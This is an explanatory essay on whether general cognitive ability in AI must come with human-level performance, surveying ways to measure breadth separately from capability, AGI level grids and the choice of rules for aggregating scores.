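# Must general cognitive ability come with human-level performance?

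## What is the question, and why is it open?

Most researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to solve, or learn to solve, a very wide range of problems. Humans are the clearest example. Our close relatives, chimpanzees, have brains broadly similar in build to ours and about a third the size, yet people learn algebra, contract law, celestial navigation and diesel engine repair, and chimpanzees learn none of these. Humans did not evolve these skills either, since knowing contract law, for example, did not help our distant ancestors have more children. People learn them after birth, using abilities that evolved for other purposes, so those abilities must work on a great many problems besides the ones they evolved for.

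Humans can learn a wide range of things, and they also perform at a certain standard. An adult can hold a handful of digits in mind, play passable chess after some practice, and multiply two large numbers slowly and with mistakes. No other animal clearly shows the same range, so writers often treat the range and the standard as one property. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls humans the only existing example of general intelligence. A single example can't show whether the two must occur together or just happen to in humans.

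According to Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), we do not know whether a very wide range of ability and roughly human performance have to go together in minds built quite differently from ours. Its entry *relative ability* treats general intelligence as a capability in its own right that could come in weaker and stronger grades. We can then imagine an "infrahuman" general intelligence, which would be general but weaker than a human, as well as a superhuman one. The entry suggests that we have not seen the infrahuman kind because the gap between humans and chimpanzees is so large that no animal has human generality at a lower level, but AI might develop along another path.

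The claim is only that nothing known so far rules out a general but weak mind, not that such a mind exists or that anyone knows how to build one.

### Breadth, level and the disputed case

*Breadth*, or generality, is the range of problems a mind can solve or learn to solve. *Level*, or capability, is how well it performs, or how hard the problems it can solve are. A pocket calculator does long division at a very high level but has almost no breadth. An eight-year-old can learn a language, a card game, some arithmetic and how to lie, all at a modest level.

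A mind's *ability profile* is the list of its levels of ability at each kind of task, before anyone combines them into a single number. Hendrycks and colleagues drew up such a list for AI models, with ten cognitive abilities worth up to ten points each. OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored ten for reading and writing, ten for mathematics, four for working memory and zero for storing new long-term memories, for a total of 57 out of 100. Another system could reach 57 with a very different profile, by scoring five or six on everything. So "overall human-level performance", meaning performance that roughly matches a typical human's over many tasks taken together, is an incomplete description unless the writer says how the tasks are combined. The Arbital entry advises against "human-equivalent" for a related reason. The word suggests a machine that is about as good as a person at both conversation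 and arithmetic, which is unlikely.

*Mind design* means a mind's architecture, learning method, inborn equipment and resources, whether they come from evolution or engineers. All humans share roughly one design, so testing more of them won't answer the question. The eight-year-old doesn't answer it either. A child has broad abilities and is weaker than an adult, but only because the same design is still developing.

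With breadth and level apart, minds fall into four groups:

| | Below human level | At least human level |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A chess program of 1966, playing a human master | AlphaGo, playing Go |
| **Broad** | *Disputed.* Possible cases: some AI models since 2022; a kind of mind nobody has yet seen | An adult human |

In the table's top row, "level" refers to performance on the one task the system does, while in the bottom row it refers to performance across many tasks. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, would score close to zero if its performance were averaged over everything people do. Confusing the two senses can make breadth seem to produce level, because each new task a system takes on raises its average.

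Three of the four cells are easy to fill. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes AlphaGo as superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else. The remaining cell is for a *broad but subhuman mind*, which handles a very wide range of problems but does worse than people overall.

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew a finer version of this grid, with several grades of performance for both narrow and general systems. They placed chatbots such as ChatGPT in the lowest general grade, "Emerging AGI" (artificial general intelligence). According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, systems in this grade are equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Whether that is below human level depends on which humans are the standard. The next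 grade requires the performance of a median skilled adult on most tasks, and according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), no general system had reached it by around 2024. By that standard, there were already systems in the disputed cell, where ability is general but performance is below human level.

An earlier candidate is Gato, which DeepMind presented in 2022 as a "generalist agent". The Independent's *'The Game is Over'* reported that Gato could do tasks as different as stacking blocks and writing poetry, and that Nando de Freitas, a lead researcher at the company, thought it only needed scaling up to rival human intelligence. If Gato was broad, it was plainly also weak. But a sceptic can deny that it was broad by arguing that being trained on many tasks is not the same as being able to learn new ones.

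Ben Goertzel, who brought the term AGI into general use, makes this sort of objection against large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), he classes the models of that year as narrow. He argues that their scope is closed, covering a subset of the tasks exemplified on the internet but not contexts of a very different kind. He grants that this scope is still wider than any single person's, which is why the models don't look narrow to their users. So observers can agree about everything a system does and still put it in different rows of the table, because one counts the tasks it performs and another asks what it could go on to learn. Evidence about newer AI models would have to settle whether they belong in the disputed cell or have already passed out of it on the right-hand side.

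"Broad" can also be defined so loosely that it is trivial to find a mind that is broad but performs below humans. The Kurzweil Library's *Essentials of general intelligence* places generality on a continuum from hard-coded responses, through the flexible learning of an animal such as a dog, to human general learning. By that standard, a dog is somewhat general and certainly performs below humans. This usage is reasonable, but it doesn't address the hard case of a mind whose range comes near the human range while its performance does not.

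### What "must" could mean

To ask whether breadth *must* come with human-level performance is to ask one of three things, and quite different evidence bears on each.

The answer might be yes by definition, if "general intelligence" means, among other things, performing as well as a human. No experiment could then show otherwise, and for the same reason we would learn nothing about minds from the answer.

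General ability might instead require human-level performance because of how computation or cognition works. Whatever makes a mind of any design general would then also make it at least as good as a human overall. One reason to think so is that people outdo chimpanzees at thousands of seemingly unrelated tasks, and it would be odd if each had its own explanation. More likely, the tasks share some underlying mental work that humans do better. That would explain why abilities arrive together, but not why they should arrive at human level. A shared learning mechanism could apply to everything and still be slow, shallow and prone to forgetting. A defender of necessity must therefore also argue that the mechanism doesn't generalise at all below a threshold of roughly human strength.

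Nobody has shown that there is such a threshold, or that there isn't. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, leaves open whether a little more scale would bring AI to human generality, much as human brains are larger versions of something like a chimpanzee's, or whether current systems lack one or more essential components. Goertzel's "core AGI hypothesis" holds that building a system with broad scope and strong generalisation is qualitatively different from building a narrower one. Even a sharp jump into breadth would not settle the question, since it could happen at any level of performance. Goertzel gives "human-level or greater" as an example of sufficiently broad *scope*, and readers can easily miss that he is using humans as a measure of breadth, not performance.

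There are also reasons to expect a trade-off between breadth and level. Goertzel points out that no real system, given limited time and memory, can be good at learning everything, and that each will be unacceptably slow at some things. A mind that spreads fixed resources over more kinds of problem may do worse at each. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in an interview with Scientific American, goes further and denies that general intelligence exists. She thinks cognitive abilities can be in tension, as in young children, who are fast, flexible learners but poor long-term planners because their minds are changing so quickly. Her example shows that a gain in one ability can weaken another, but it would take evidence from many abilities together to show that greater breadth lowers the overall level of performance.

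Finally, the link might hold in practice, for the minds that evolution or engineers actually produce, without being a law of cognition. Large brains use a lot of energy, and perhaps natural selection never favors a broad mind that performs poorly. Companies may have little reason to stop at a broad but weak system when they could make it stronger. Both ideas are conjectures, but pressures like these could explain a link in practice. Goertzel also predicts that by the time an AI can match people across all domains, it will be vastly superhuman in many of them, since ordinary computers already beat people at multiplying large numbers. If he is right, the broad minds that engineers build may never be at human level overall, because they would be below it in some respects and far above it in others until the last weakness disappeared.

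A single mind that had broad abilities but performed below human level would refute the claim about cognition, while the practical claim would still hold as a tendency with an exception. A hundred broad minds that all performed at human level would support the practical claim. They would support the claim about cognition only to the extent that their designs differed.

### The converse claim

The question is whether a system with broad cognitive abilities must also perform at human level. Whether human-level performance requires breadth is a separate question, but people often present evidence on one as evidence on the other. AlphaGo, for example, shows that very high performance on one task doesn't require breadth, which doesn't help settle whether a broad system must perform well.

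The converse is more interesting when the performance covers many tasks. Suppose a thousand programs are each as good as a competent person at one job, and a switchboard sends every request to the right program. The assembly performs at human level on those thousand jobs, but it can do nothing with a job that isn't on the list, whereas a person would start to learn it. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) raises this objection to definitions of AGI that count tasks: a very large collection of narrow abilities can come close to satisfying such a definition without having what the definition was meant to capture. AI Impacts (2022), a research project on the future of AI, explicitly allows such an assembly. It defines human-level machine intelligence by what a *set* of AI systems can do together across virtually all tasks, and notes that no single human brain would qualify, because no one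 person matches every other person at everything.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) fairly states a practical reply to worries about the switchboard, which is that demanding further "generality" begins to look like metaphysics if a system produces expert work across a wide range of paid jobs. That may be true for an employer. But the paper also points out that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that whoever makes the claim usually chooses the set. Human-level performance on a fixed list of tasks therefore does not establish breadth, at least if breadth includes the ability to learn what is not on the list.

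### How the word "AGI" hides the question

The physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 for systems that would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. Goertzel arrived at the phrase independently, as the title of a book of research papers published in 2005. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, took part in the discussion that led to the title. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in Scientific American that the term caught on among researchers who thought their field had become too narrow, with projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue. She says they wanted to return to the old goal of machines that were both broadly capable and humanlike.

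Many current definitions of AGI require both breadth and human-level performance. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind statement that Legg co-wrote, defines AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Hendrycks and colleagues also require both, but name them separately, as the versatility and the proficiency of a well-educated adult.

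Goertzel, by contrast, separates general intelligence from human-level performance. For him, AGI is intelligence that isn't tied to a highly specific set of tasks, generalises to very unfamiliar contexts, and interprets its tasks flexibly in light of the wider world. He calls an AI that can also do everything people can do with their intelligence "human-capable AGI". Goertzel (2007) had already complained that he understood "human-like" but that "human level" was poorly defined for a radically non-human intelligence. Even so, Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, still uses humans as the benchmark, describing the field's aim as general intelligence comparable to that of human beings, and perhaps eventually greater.

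*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that human-level AI and AGI cannot be equivalent because people are not general intelligences at all. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) adds that human competence reflects adaptation to a narrow range of ecological and cultural tasks, and that "human-level" has no fixed reference point because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. These are good reasons not to call humans *perfectly* general, but they don't undermine the comparison with chimpanzees, which requires only a difference in degree.

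How we define AGI doesn't determine which minds are possible. A broad but subhuman mind would not count as AGI under DeepMind's wording and might well count under Goertzel's, but neither definition settles whether such a mind could exist. The definition does affect what people look for. According to the Arbital entry, some traits relevant to safety, such as awareness of the big picture, might follow from generality itself and so could appear before overall performance reaches human level. Someone who watches only for human-level scores could miss these traits.

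The word "general" is also associated with psychology. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the *positive manifold*, and they call the statistical factor that summarises it *g*, following Charles Spearman's 1904 proposal. Suppose g correlates 0.8 with a vocabulary test, 0.7 with an arithmetic test and 0.6 with a block puzzle, and the tests have nothing else in common. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their correlations with g: 0.56 for vocabulary and arithmetic, 0.48 for vocabulary and the block puzzle, and 0.42 for arithmetic and the block puzzle. Researchers have long disputed what g measures in the mind, if anything, but it describes differences among individuals of one species. Adding ten points to everybody's score on all three tests, or taking ten away, would leave these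 correlations unchanged.

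## Can breadth be measured separately from level?

The factor g describes a population, so it doesn't measure how broad any single mind is. A group of people whose test scores correlate strongly could still include a few extreme specialists. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure that applies to one individual at a time, whether a person, a rat or a program. The measure requires a set of problems, the difficulty of each, and a record of which ones the individual solved.

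No mind with limited resources can solve every problem, so they count a mind as fully general if it solves all the problems up to some difficulty, however low. They count a mind as specialised if it solves some very hard problems but fails at easy ones.

### The generality measure

Plot difficulty, h, along the horizontal axis. Above each difficulty, plot the share of problems of that difficulty that the agent solves, ψ(h), which runs from 0 to 1. *Capability*, Ψ, is the area under this curve:

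Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

An agent that solves every problem up to difficulty 3 and none harder has a capability of 3. If a test has far more easy problems than hard ones, the extra easy problems raise the agent's average score but don't change its capability.

The next quantity, M, depends on where along the axis the successes lie:

M = ∫ h·ψ(h) dh

M grows when more of the agent's successes are on hard problems. For a given capability, M is smallest when the agent solves all the easiest problems and then stops dead, and its value is then Ψ²/2. *Spread* measures how far an agent departs from that pattern:

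S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Generality is 1/S, so an agent with no spread has unlimited generality. Here are four imaginary agents on a scale of difficulty from 0 to 10:

| | Solves | Ψ | M | S | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | everything up to 3, nothing beyond | 3 | 4.5 | 0 | unlimited |
| Agent B | half the problems at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Agent C | nothing below 7, everything from 7 to 10 | 3 | 25.5 | 6.5 | 0.15 |
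| Reference human | everything up to 8, nothing beyond | 8 | 32 | 0 | unlimited |

For agent B, 2M − Ψ² is 50 − 25 = 25, and its square root is 5. Agent A is exactly as general as the human but has three-eighths of the human's capability, so by this measure it is a broad but subhuman mind. Agent B is more capable than A but less general. Agent C has the same capability as A and the lowest generality of the four.

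The human solves every problem that A solves. This holds for any two perfectly general agents, since the more capable one can do whatever the other can. It doesn't hold for B and the human, because B solves half the problems between 8 and 10 and the human solves none of them.

Weak agents can also score high on generality fairly easily. Suppose an agent solves half the problems up to difficulty 2 and none beyond. Its spread is 1, so it scores as five times as general as B, although it is just as patchy within its range. An agent that can do very little has little room to be uneven, so we should be cautious about being impressed by a system that turns out to be "general but weak".

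To compare results across tests, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rescale generality to run from −1 to 1, with 0 for an agent whose success is unrelated to difficulty. (The rescaling takes the square root of a quantity that can be negative, so one has to take the root of its absolute value and then restore the sign.) The correlations below use this version.

### What happened when people and programs took the tests

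In the first test, 496 people attempted 23 mazes. In each maze, they had to find the route through a lattice that collected the most yellow dots. Generality and capability were almost uncorrelated (0.03). About one person in eight failed more often on the easier mazes than on the harder ones, perhaps because they relied on a strategy that suits only some mazes, such as always heading for the nearest dots. No single statistical factor explained more than an eighth of the variation in scores, yet some individuals were very general. A population can therefore include general individuals without having a strong general factor.

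The second test used letter series, in which one has to continue a sequence or fill a gap. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people with 12 programs. A simple program called repdiff, which looks for arithmetic progressions such as a, c, e, g, solved some difficult series of that kind but failed on simple series with other patterns. It had higher capability but lower generality than one of the people they plotted, and most of the others were also more general than it. MagicHaskeller, a program that was not designed for letter series, scored near the middle of the human range on both measures. Programs that gave the same letter every time had low generality, except for the one that always answered "a", which happened to be right for a few of the easy series. Luck can raise measured generality when a test has so few problems.

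The results for object recognition were very different. Humans, macaques and six artificial neural networks saw a distorted image for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two clear images matched it. Across these eight groups, generality and capability correlated at 0.92. But the authors warn that the design may have caused the correlation, because the test covered only a small range of difficulties. An agent that gets almost everything right succeeds at every difficulty in such a range, so it scores high on both measures.

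They made thirteen comparisons, including chess programs, video-game players and a battery of tests for primates. Nine of the correlations lay between −0.2 and 0.2. Humans tended to be the most general group, but on one benchmark some simple learning programs were more general than people of similar capability.

These results count against a tight link between generality and capability, at least within a test, but many of the tests contain only one sort of puzzle. Someone who solves every maze up to a certain difficulty is a general maze-solver, but we can't infer from this that they would be good at contract law. The video-game comparisons, which used 45 and 49 games, come closer to testing breadth, and their correlations between generality and capability were also close to zero or slightly negative. However, all the experiments measured what the agents could already do. The authors describe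 extending the method to what agents could learn as a research programme for years to come.

### One number for both properties

An older measure combines breadth and level. Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter set it out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), beginning with the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment, in their sense, is any game, puzzle or situation in which an agent acts, observes the result and collects rewards, provided a computer could simulate it. V is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and it never exceeds 1. *Universal intelligence* is a weighted sum of these rewards over all environments:

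Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

K(μ) is the complexity of the environment μ, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most. There is no general way to compute K, so any practical test can only approximate the formula.

Breadth raises an agent's score considerably under this formula. Deep Blue scores very low because chess is a single environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions and usually repeats the best one. This learner can't work out that it should alternate between two actions, but it scores higher than Deep Blue because almost every environment has some simple regularity that it can exploit.

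This total doesn't separate breadth from level, because quite different profiles can produce the same total. Take three environments with weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. An agent that specializes in the first earns the full reward there and nothing in the other two, for a total of 1/4. An agent that is mediocre in all three earns half the reward in each, for a total of 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/16, which is also 1/4. If the two agents do equally well in every other environment, their universal intelligence is identical.

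Legg and Hutter say explicitly that their weights don't measure difficulty either. A very complex environment can still be easy, because it may give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think it is better to start with difficulty and give more weight to problems that take fewer resources to solve.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, also argue that averages hide too much, since two language models can have the same mean score when one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They therefore recommend using the curve of success against difficulty. But their formula for spread, which they present as following the 2021 paper, differs from the one in that paper. It measures how widely an agent's successes scatter around their own average difficulty, so a perfect step no longer has zero spread. This small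 change makes the measure of breadth depend on level again. In the table above, agent A would have a spread of 1.5 and the human about 6.5, making the human less than a quarter as general as A simply for solving harder problems as well. Agent C, which solves only hard problems, would tie with A.

### Grids and grades

Most AI researchers don't have a difficulty rating for every problem, so they use coarser scales. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) presents one called "Levels of AGI", the grid on which early chatbots get the lowest general grade. "Competent" is the grade for a median skilled adult. The grades above it are "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" at the 99th and "Superhuman" for outperforming everybody. The grid has only two columns for generality, narrow and general, and a general system must be able to learn new skills.

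Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, so we can't say how broad a system is until we have chosen a level. A system that performs four tasks at the 95th percentile, three at the 60th and three at the 20th has a breadth of seven tasks if the target is Competent and four if it is Expert. Raising the target can only shrink the range or leave it unchanged.

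The lowest row for AI systems begins at the level of an unskilled human, and the row below it is for things that aren't AI, such as calculators. The grid therefore has room for broad systems that are weaker than skilled adults, but not for a machine that could learn any trade but practised every one of them worse than an untrained person.

Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks should count and what share of them a general system must master. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that the mapping from human percentiles to levels needs to be specified further, and that there is no settled procedure for revising the levels or tests. Some of these problems remain in later work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the grid, says that existing tests miss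 part of the breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. *OS-MAP* (2025) applies a similar pair of axes to AI agents that operate computers, and again defines generality as the range of tasks on which an agent meets a performance threshold.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give generality its own scale, which has five grades above zero and doesn't use percentiles. A system at the first grade masters one task, and a system at the second masters a family of related tasks, such as board games. The third grade covers several domains that call on different abilities, the fourth covers most domains of human cognition, and the fifth covers all of them. They put AlphaGo at the first grade, Waymo's self-driving car at the second, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the third. They rated Claude, a later model, with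 access to tools, and it scored higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy, on power to affect its surroundings and on the complexity of the goals it can handle, even though the two have the same grade for generality.

This separates breadth from level more cleanly than the percentile grid does, but not completely. The lower grades require "mastery", and the middle ones require a system to operate "successfully", so a system that attempted everything and did it all badly would have no obvious grade. The ratings are also the authors' judgments of each system rather than results from a common test.

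### Measuring learning instead

The measures so far have mostly rated what an agent can already do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill is a poor guide to intelligence because developers can reach any level of it with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. He proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills over some scope of tasks, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. If two programs begin with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent on his account.

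Chollet also has a good explanation of why we tend to conflate skill and generality. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that could be applied to many other things. We can therefore safely infer general ability from a person's skill at chess, but not from a chess program's, because the programmers had the general ability.

Learning efficiency bears directly on Goertzel's complaint that performing many tasks is different from being able to take on new ones, but it isn't the same as breadth. One learner might pick up a hundred kinds of task slowly, and another only ten kinds but quickly. To rank them, we'd have to decide how to weigh speed against breadth. Chollet designed his own benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to test for a human-like form of general intelligence, and based it on starting knowledge close to what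 he takes humans to be born with. This makes comparisons between people and machines fairer, but the benchmark would be less informative about a mind that started with very different knowledge.

### Who decides what is difficult?

The main weakness of generality as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues define it is that it depends on the difficulty scale. Suppose a machine can do any arithmetic but can't recognise anything it sees. If difficulty is based on how often people fail, recognising faces and furniture is easy, say from 0 to 5, while arithmetic with long numbers runs from 5 to 10. The machine fails every easy problem and solves every hard one. Its capability is 5 and its spread is about 7.1, the highest possible for that capability, so it counts as an extreme specialist.

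If we instead base difficulty on the amount of computation each problem requires, arithmetic moves to the bottom of the scale and vision to the top. The same machine, with the same answers, now solves every problem up to difficulty 5 and none above it, so its capability is still 5 but it is perfectly general. A person who recognises everything but can't do long arithmetic goes from perfectly general to extremely specialised. On a scale based on human failures, problems that humans are good at count as easy, so it is unsurprising if humans look general.

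We can make *any* agent perfectly general by ranking the problems it solves as the easiest, so the measure is meaningful only if we fix the difficulty scale for independent reasons. But if two agents are perfectly general on the same scale, one of them must be able to do everything the other does. No scale can therefore make both the arithmetic machine and the person perfectly general, because each solves problems that the other can't. If we choose a scale on which humans are perfectly general, a weaker mind can match their generality only if its abilities all fall within theirs. A weaker mind that can solve some problems humans can't will look specialised on that scale, even if its range is enormous.

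The effect also appears in real data. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species by their petal and sepal measurements. They first called a flower difficult if the flowers most similar to it belonged to other species, and the correlation between generality and capability was −0.32. They then analysed the same programs and flowers but based difficulty on how many questions a decision tree needed to classify the flower. The correlation became 0.11, and a different program was the most general.

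A scale can explicitly use human performance as its standard. In one comparison of video-game systems, the pass mark for each game was a human's score, so the human passed every game by definition. A game counted as harder the more systems fell short of that mark. Legg and Hutter's measure also depends on a chosen standard, because the length of the shortest program depends on the computer, or "reference machine", that runs it. Changing the reference machine changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of ten bits can change a weight about a thousandfold. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the idealised agent AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence if it is defined with the same reference machine as the measure. The book suggests choosing the machine by a neutral rule, such as the fewest internal states.

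A poor difficulty scale can also make an animal look less general than it is. Ten rats had to tell a new odour from ones they had already smelled, with up to 72 odours to remember. Most did about equally well however many there were, so they score low on the measure of generality. But the number of odours may not be what makes the task hard for a rat. We can't tell from the curve alone whether the animal is erratic or the researcher has put the problems in the wrong order.

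The best answer to this is to derive difficulty from the problems themselves, without looking at who solves them. The letter series test did so using Levin's Kt, which combines the length of a program that solves a problem with the time it takes to run. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests Kt as a possible replacement for the uncomputable complexity measure in Legg and Hutter's formula. On this scale, people still had an average generality of 0.45, and series with a higher Kt tended to be harder for them. This is some evidence that human generality isn't just an artefact of difficulty scales based on human performance. But letter series are a small and tidy part of what people do, and there is no agreed way to place completing a letter series, repairing an engine and handling an awkward conversation on one scale of difficulty.

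### Separate scales and real minds

Agent A shows that, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues define the terms, a mind can be described without contradiction as fully general and much weaker than a human. If general ability must come with human-level performance, the reason must be something other than these definitions.

Being able to measure breadth and level separately doesn't mean that anyone could build agent A. We measure the temperature and pressure of a gas with different instruments, and we can write down any pair of values, yet heating the gas in a sealed, rigid tank raises both. Breadth and level could be linked in a similar way. Whatever lets a mind solve all kinds of easy problems might also let it solve many hard ones.

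The near-zero correlations are only weak evidence against such a link. Everyone who solved the mazes was human, so if generality requires some minimum of mental power, they were all above it, and comparing them with one another could not reveal it. Many of the programs were built for one kind of task, so their results are weak evidence about minds with a wide range.

A more useful case would be a system that solves nearly all the easy problems in a very varied collection but fails at a much lower difficulty than people do, with difficulty measured independently of both the system and people. In 2021, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues remarked that large language models were reasonably good at a wide range of very simple tasks. If that was right, the models of that time had a curve something like agent A's.

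## Is "overall human-level performance" one thing?

Agent A falls short of the human on a single scale of difficulty. Most real comparisons are between two ability profiles with no such scale, so we can't say which mind is better overall without a rule for combining the scores.

Suppose an ordinary adult scores 100 on each of five families of task. A machine scores 300 at calculation, 150 at recalling facts, 60 at writing, 40 at planning and 20 at handling objects. Whether it has reached human level overall depends on the rule:

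| Rule | Machine's overall score | How many times better it must get at everything to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 114 | already there |
| Geometric mean | 74 | 1.4 |
| Mean, with each score capped at 100 | 64 | 5 |
| Median | 60 | 1.7 |
| Harmonic mean | 49 | 2.0 |
| Minimum | 20 | 5 |

The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five scores. The harmonic mean is five divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, so low scores reduce it even more.

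The machine is already better than a person if we judge it by the plain mean of its scores. To reach human level on its lowest score, it has to become five times as good at everything. Its scores would then be 1,500, 750, 300, 200 and 100, with a mean of 570. It would equal people at handling objects and be fifteen times as good as they are at calculation. A machine whose scores stay in these proportions can never equal humans on all five tasks at the same time.

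Some rules are clearly worse than others. A pocket calculator that scores a million for calculation and zero for everything else has a plain mean of 200,000, but nobody thinks it is two thousand times as capable as a person. The minimum is no better, since it gives a blind mathematician zero if one of the families is vision. Even without these two rules, the others can disagree about whether a machine has reached human level. If all our machine's scores rose by half, its geometric mean would be 110, above the human score of 100, but its median would be only 90.

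Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, puts most of these rules into one formula. For n scores, s₁ to sₙ:

M = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the plain mean at p = 1 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. In Fourati's version of GPT-5's ten scores, the plain mean is 58, the geometric mean 16 and the harmonic mean 0. The 16 is partly a convention, because one zero makes any geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces GPT-5's zero for storing new memories with a tiny positive number. A number a million times smaller would have given about 4.

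Fourati thinks the plain mean hides serious weaknesses and the harmonic mean is too harsh on uneven systems, so he averages the result over every p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24. The argument for counting weaknesses so heavily is that human abilities depend on one another. Reasoning uses working memory, for example, and learning needs durable storage, so one weak part can hold back the whole. This is a good reason to penalise weaknesses in a mind built like ours, but a different design may have different dependencies. A program that can search its own notes may lose less than we would by being unable to form memories.

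The weights matter as much as the rule. Hendrycks and colleagues weight their ten abilities equally to prioritise breadth. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that this gives a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage the same credit as one that scores 90% on knowledge and zero on speed. Being unable to retain anything new is surely a worse defect than being slow, perhaps twice as bad or perhaps ten times, but it is hard to see how an experiment could measure the difference.

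### Which humans, and which tasks?

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. Changing the list of tasks can change the verdict even if the machine stays the same. If we split "handling objects" into cooking, sewing and carpentry, and our machine scores 20 at each, its plain mean falls from 114 to 87.

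*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* is unusually explicit about which humans a system should be compared with. It proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions and with the same tools as the machine. It doesn't combine its ten faculties into one score, but would calculate the share of the sample that the system outperforms on each. According to the paper, a system above the human median on all ten would match the capabilities of at least half the sample.

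Half of people would be below the median on any one faculty, but it would be a different half for each. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be below the median on all of them, and the same share would be above it on all of them. Human abilities are positively correlated, so the real shares would be larger, but both would be under half unless the correlations were perfect. Most people would therefore fail a test that required them to match the median on every faculty. Being as good as the typical human at each thing is a harder standard than being as good as a typical human, and writers who use "human level" often don't make clear which they mean.

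### The case against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that there is no right rule, though all this might just show that we haven't found it yet. They reject what they call the linear model of intelligence, on which, according to their summary of the paper, we can roughly rank everything from nematodes through frogs, cats and apes to humans. On this model, AI moves up the same scale, from narrow systems to human-level ones and then to superintelligence.

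They object to using humans as the standard. The standard shifts, since mastery of chess counted as a pinnacle of intellect until machines achieved it. It is also centred on our species, and they ask why apes, which presumably have general intelligence too, aren't the standard instead. People find language easy and abstract logic hard, and a standard built around us will favour what we are good at.

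We can still use the standard despite these two complaints. We could stop it shifting by writing it down and sticking to it. A question about whether other minds must match humans almost has to use humans as the comparison, although we would still need to defend the choice of tasks.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's more basic complaint about vagueness is that they see no non-arbitrary way to combine a system's abilities into one score. Suppose Model X sorts all cognitive tasks into types, weights each type, and combines a system's results into a score, perhaps with a severe penalty for incompetence at anything important. If Model X gives the system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be a Model Y, about as plausible, that gives a very different number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence by goals and environments, much as Legg and Hutter do, and there are a great many of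 both to sort and weigh. Humans, after all, do badly in most environments, including the deep sea, the Earth's crust and interstellar space. Legg and Hutter get a single number by weighting environments by simplicity, but other weightings are available.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that a single capacity underlies performance on every task. If one did, we could measure it directly instead of deciding how much each task counts. Seeing the positions of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, yet there is little reason to treat it as the same capacity as solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out would exclude a large part of most people's cognition, but including it means deciding how much it counts. IQ tests don't solve the problem, because even if puzzle-solving correlates with wider ability in humans, it may not do so in other kinds of mind.

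They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and subhuman at others, with errors few people would make. Mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle would be enough to place a system well below us if intelligence lay along one line, but otherwise it shows only that the system has a blind spot, much as optical illusions show that we have some.

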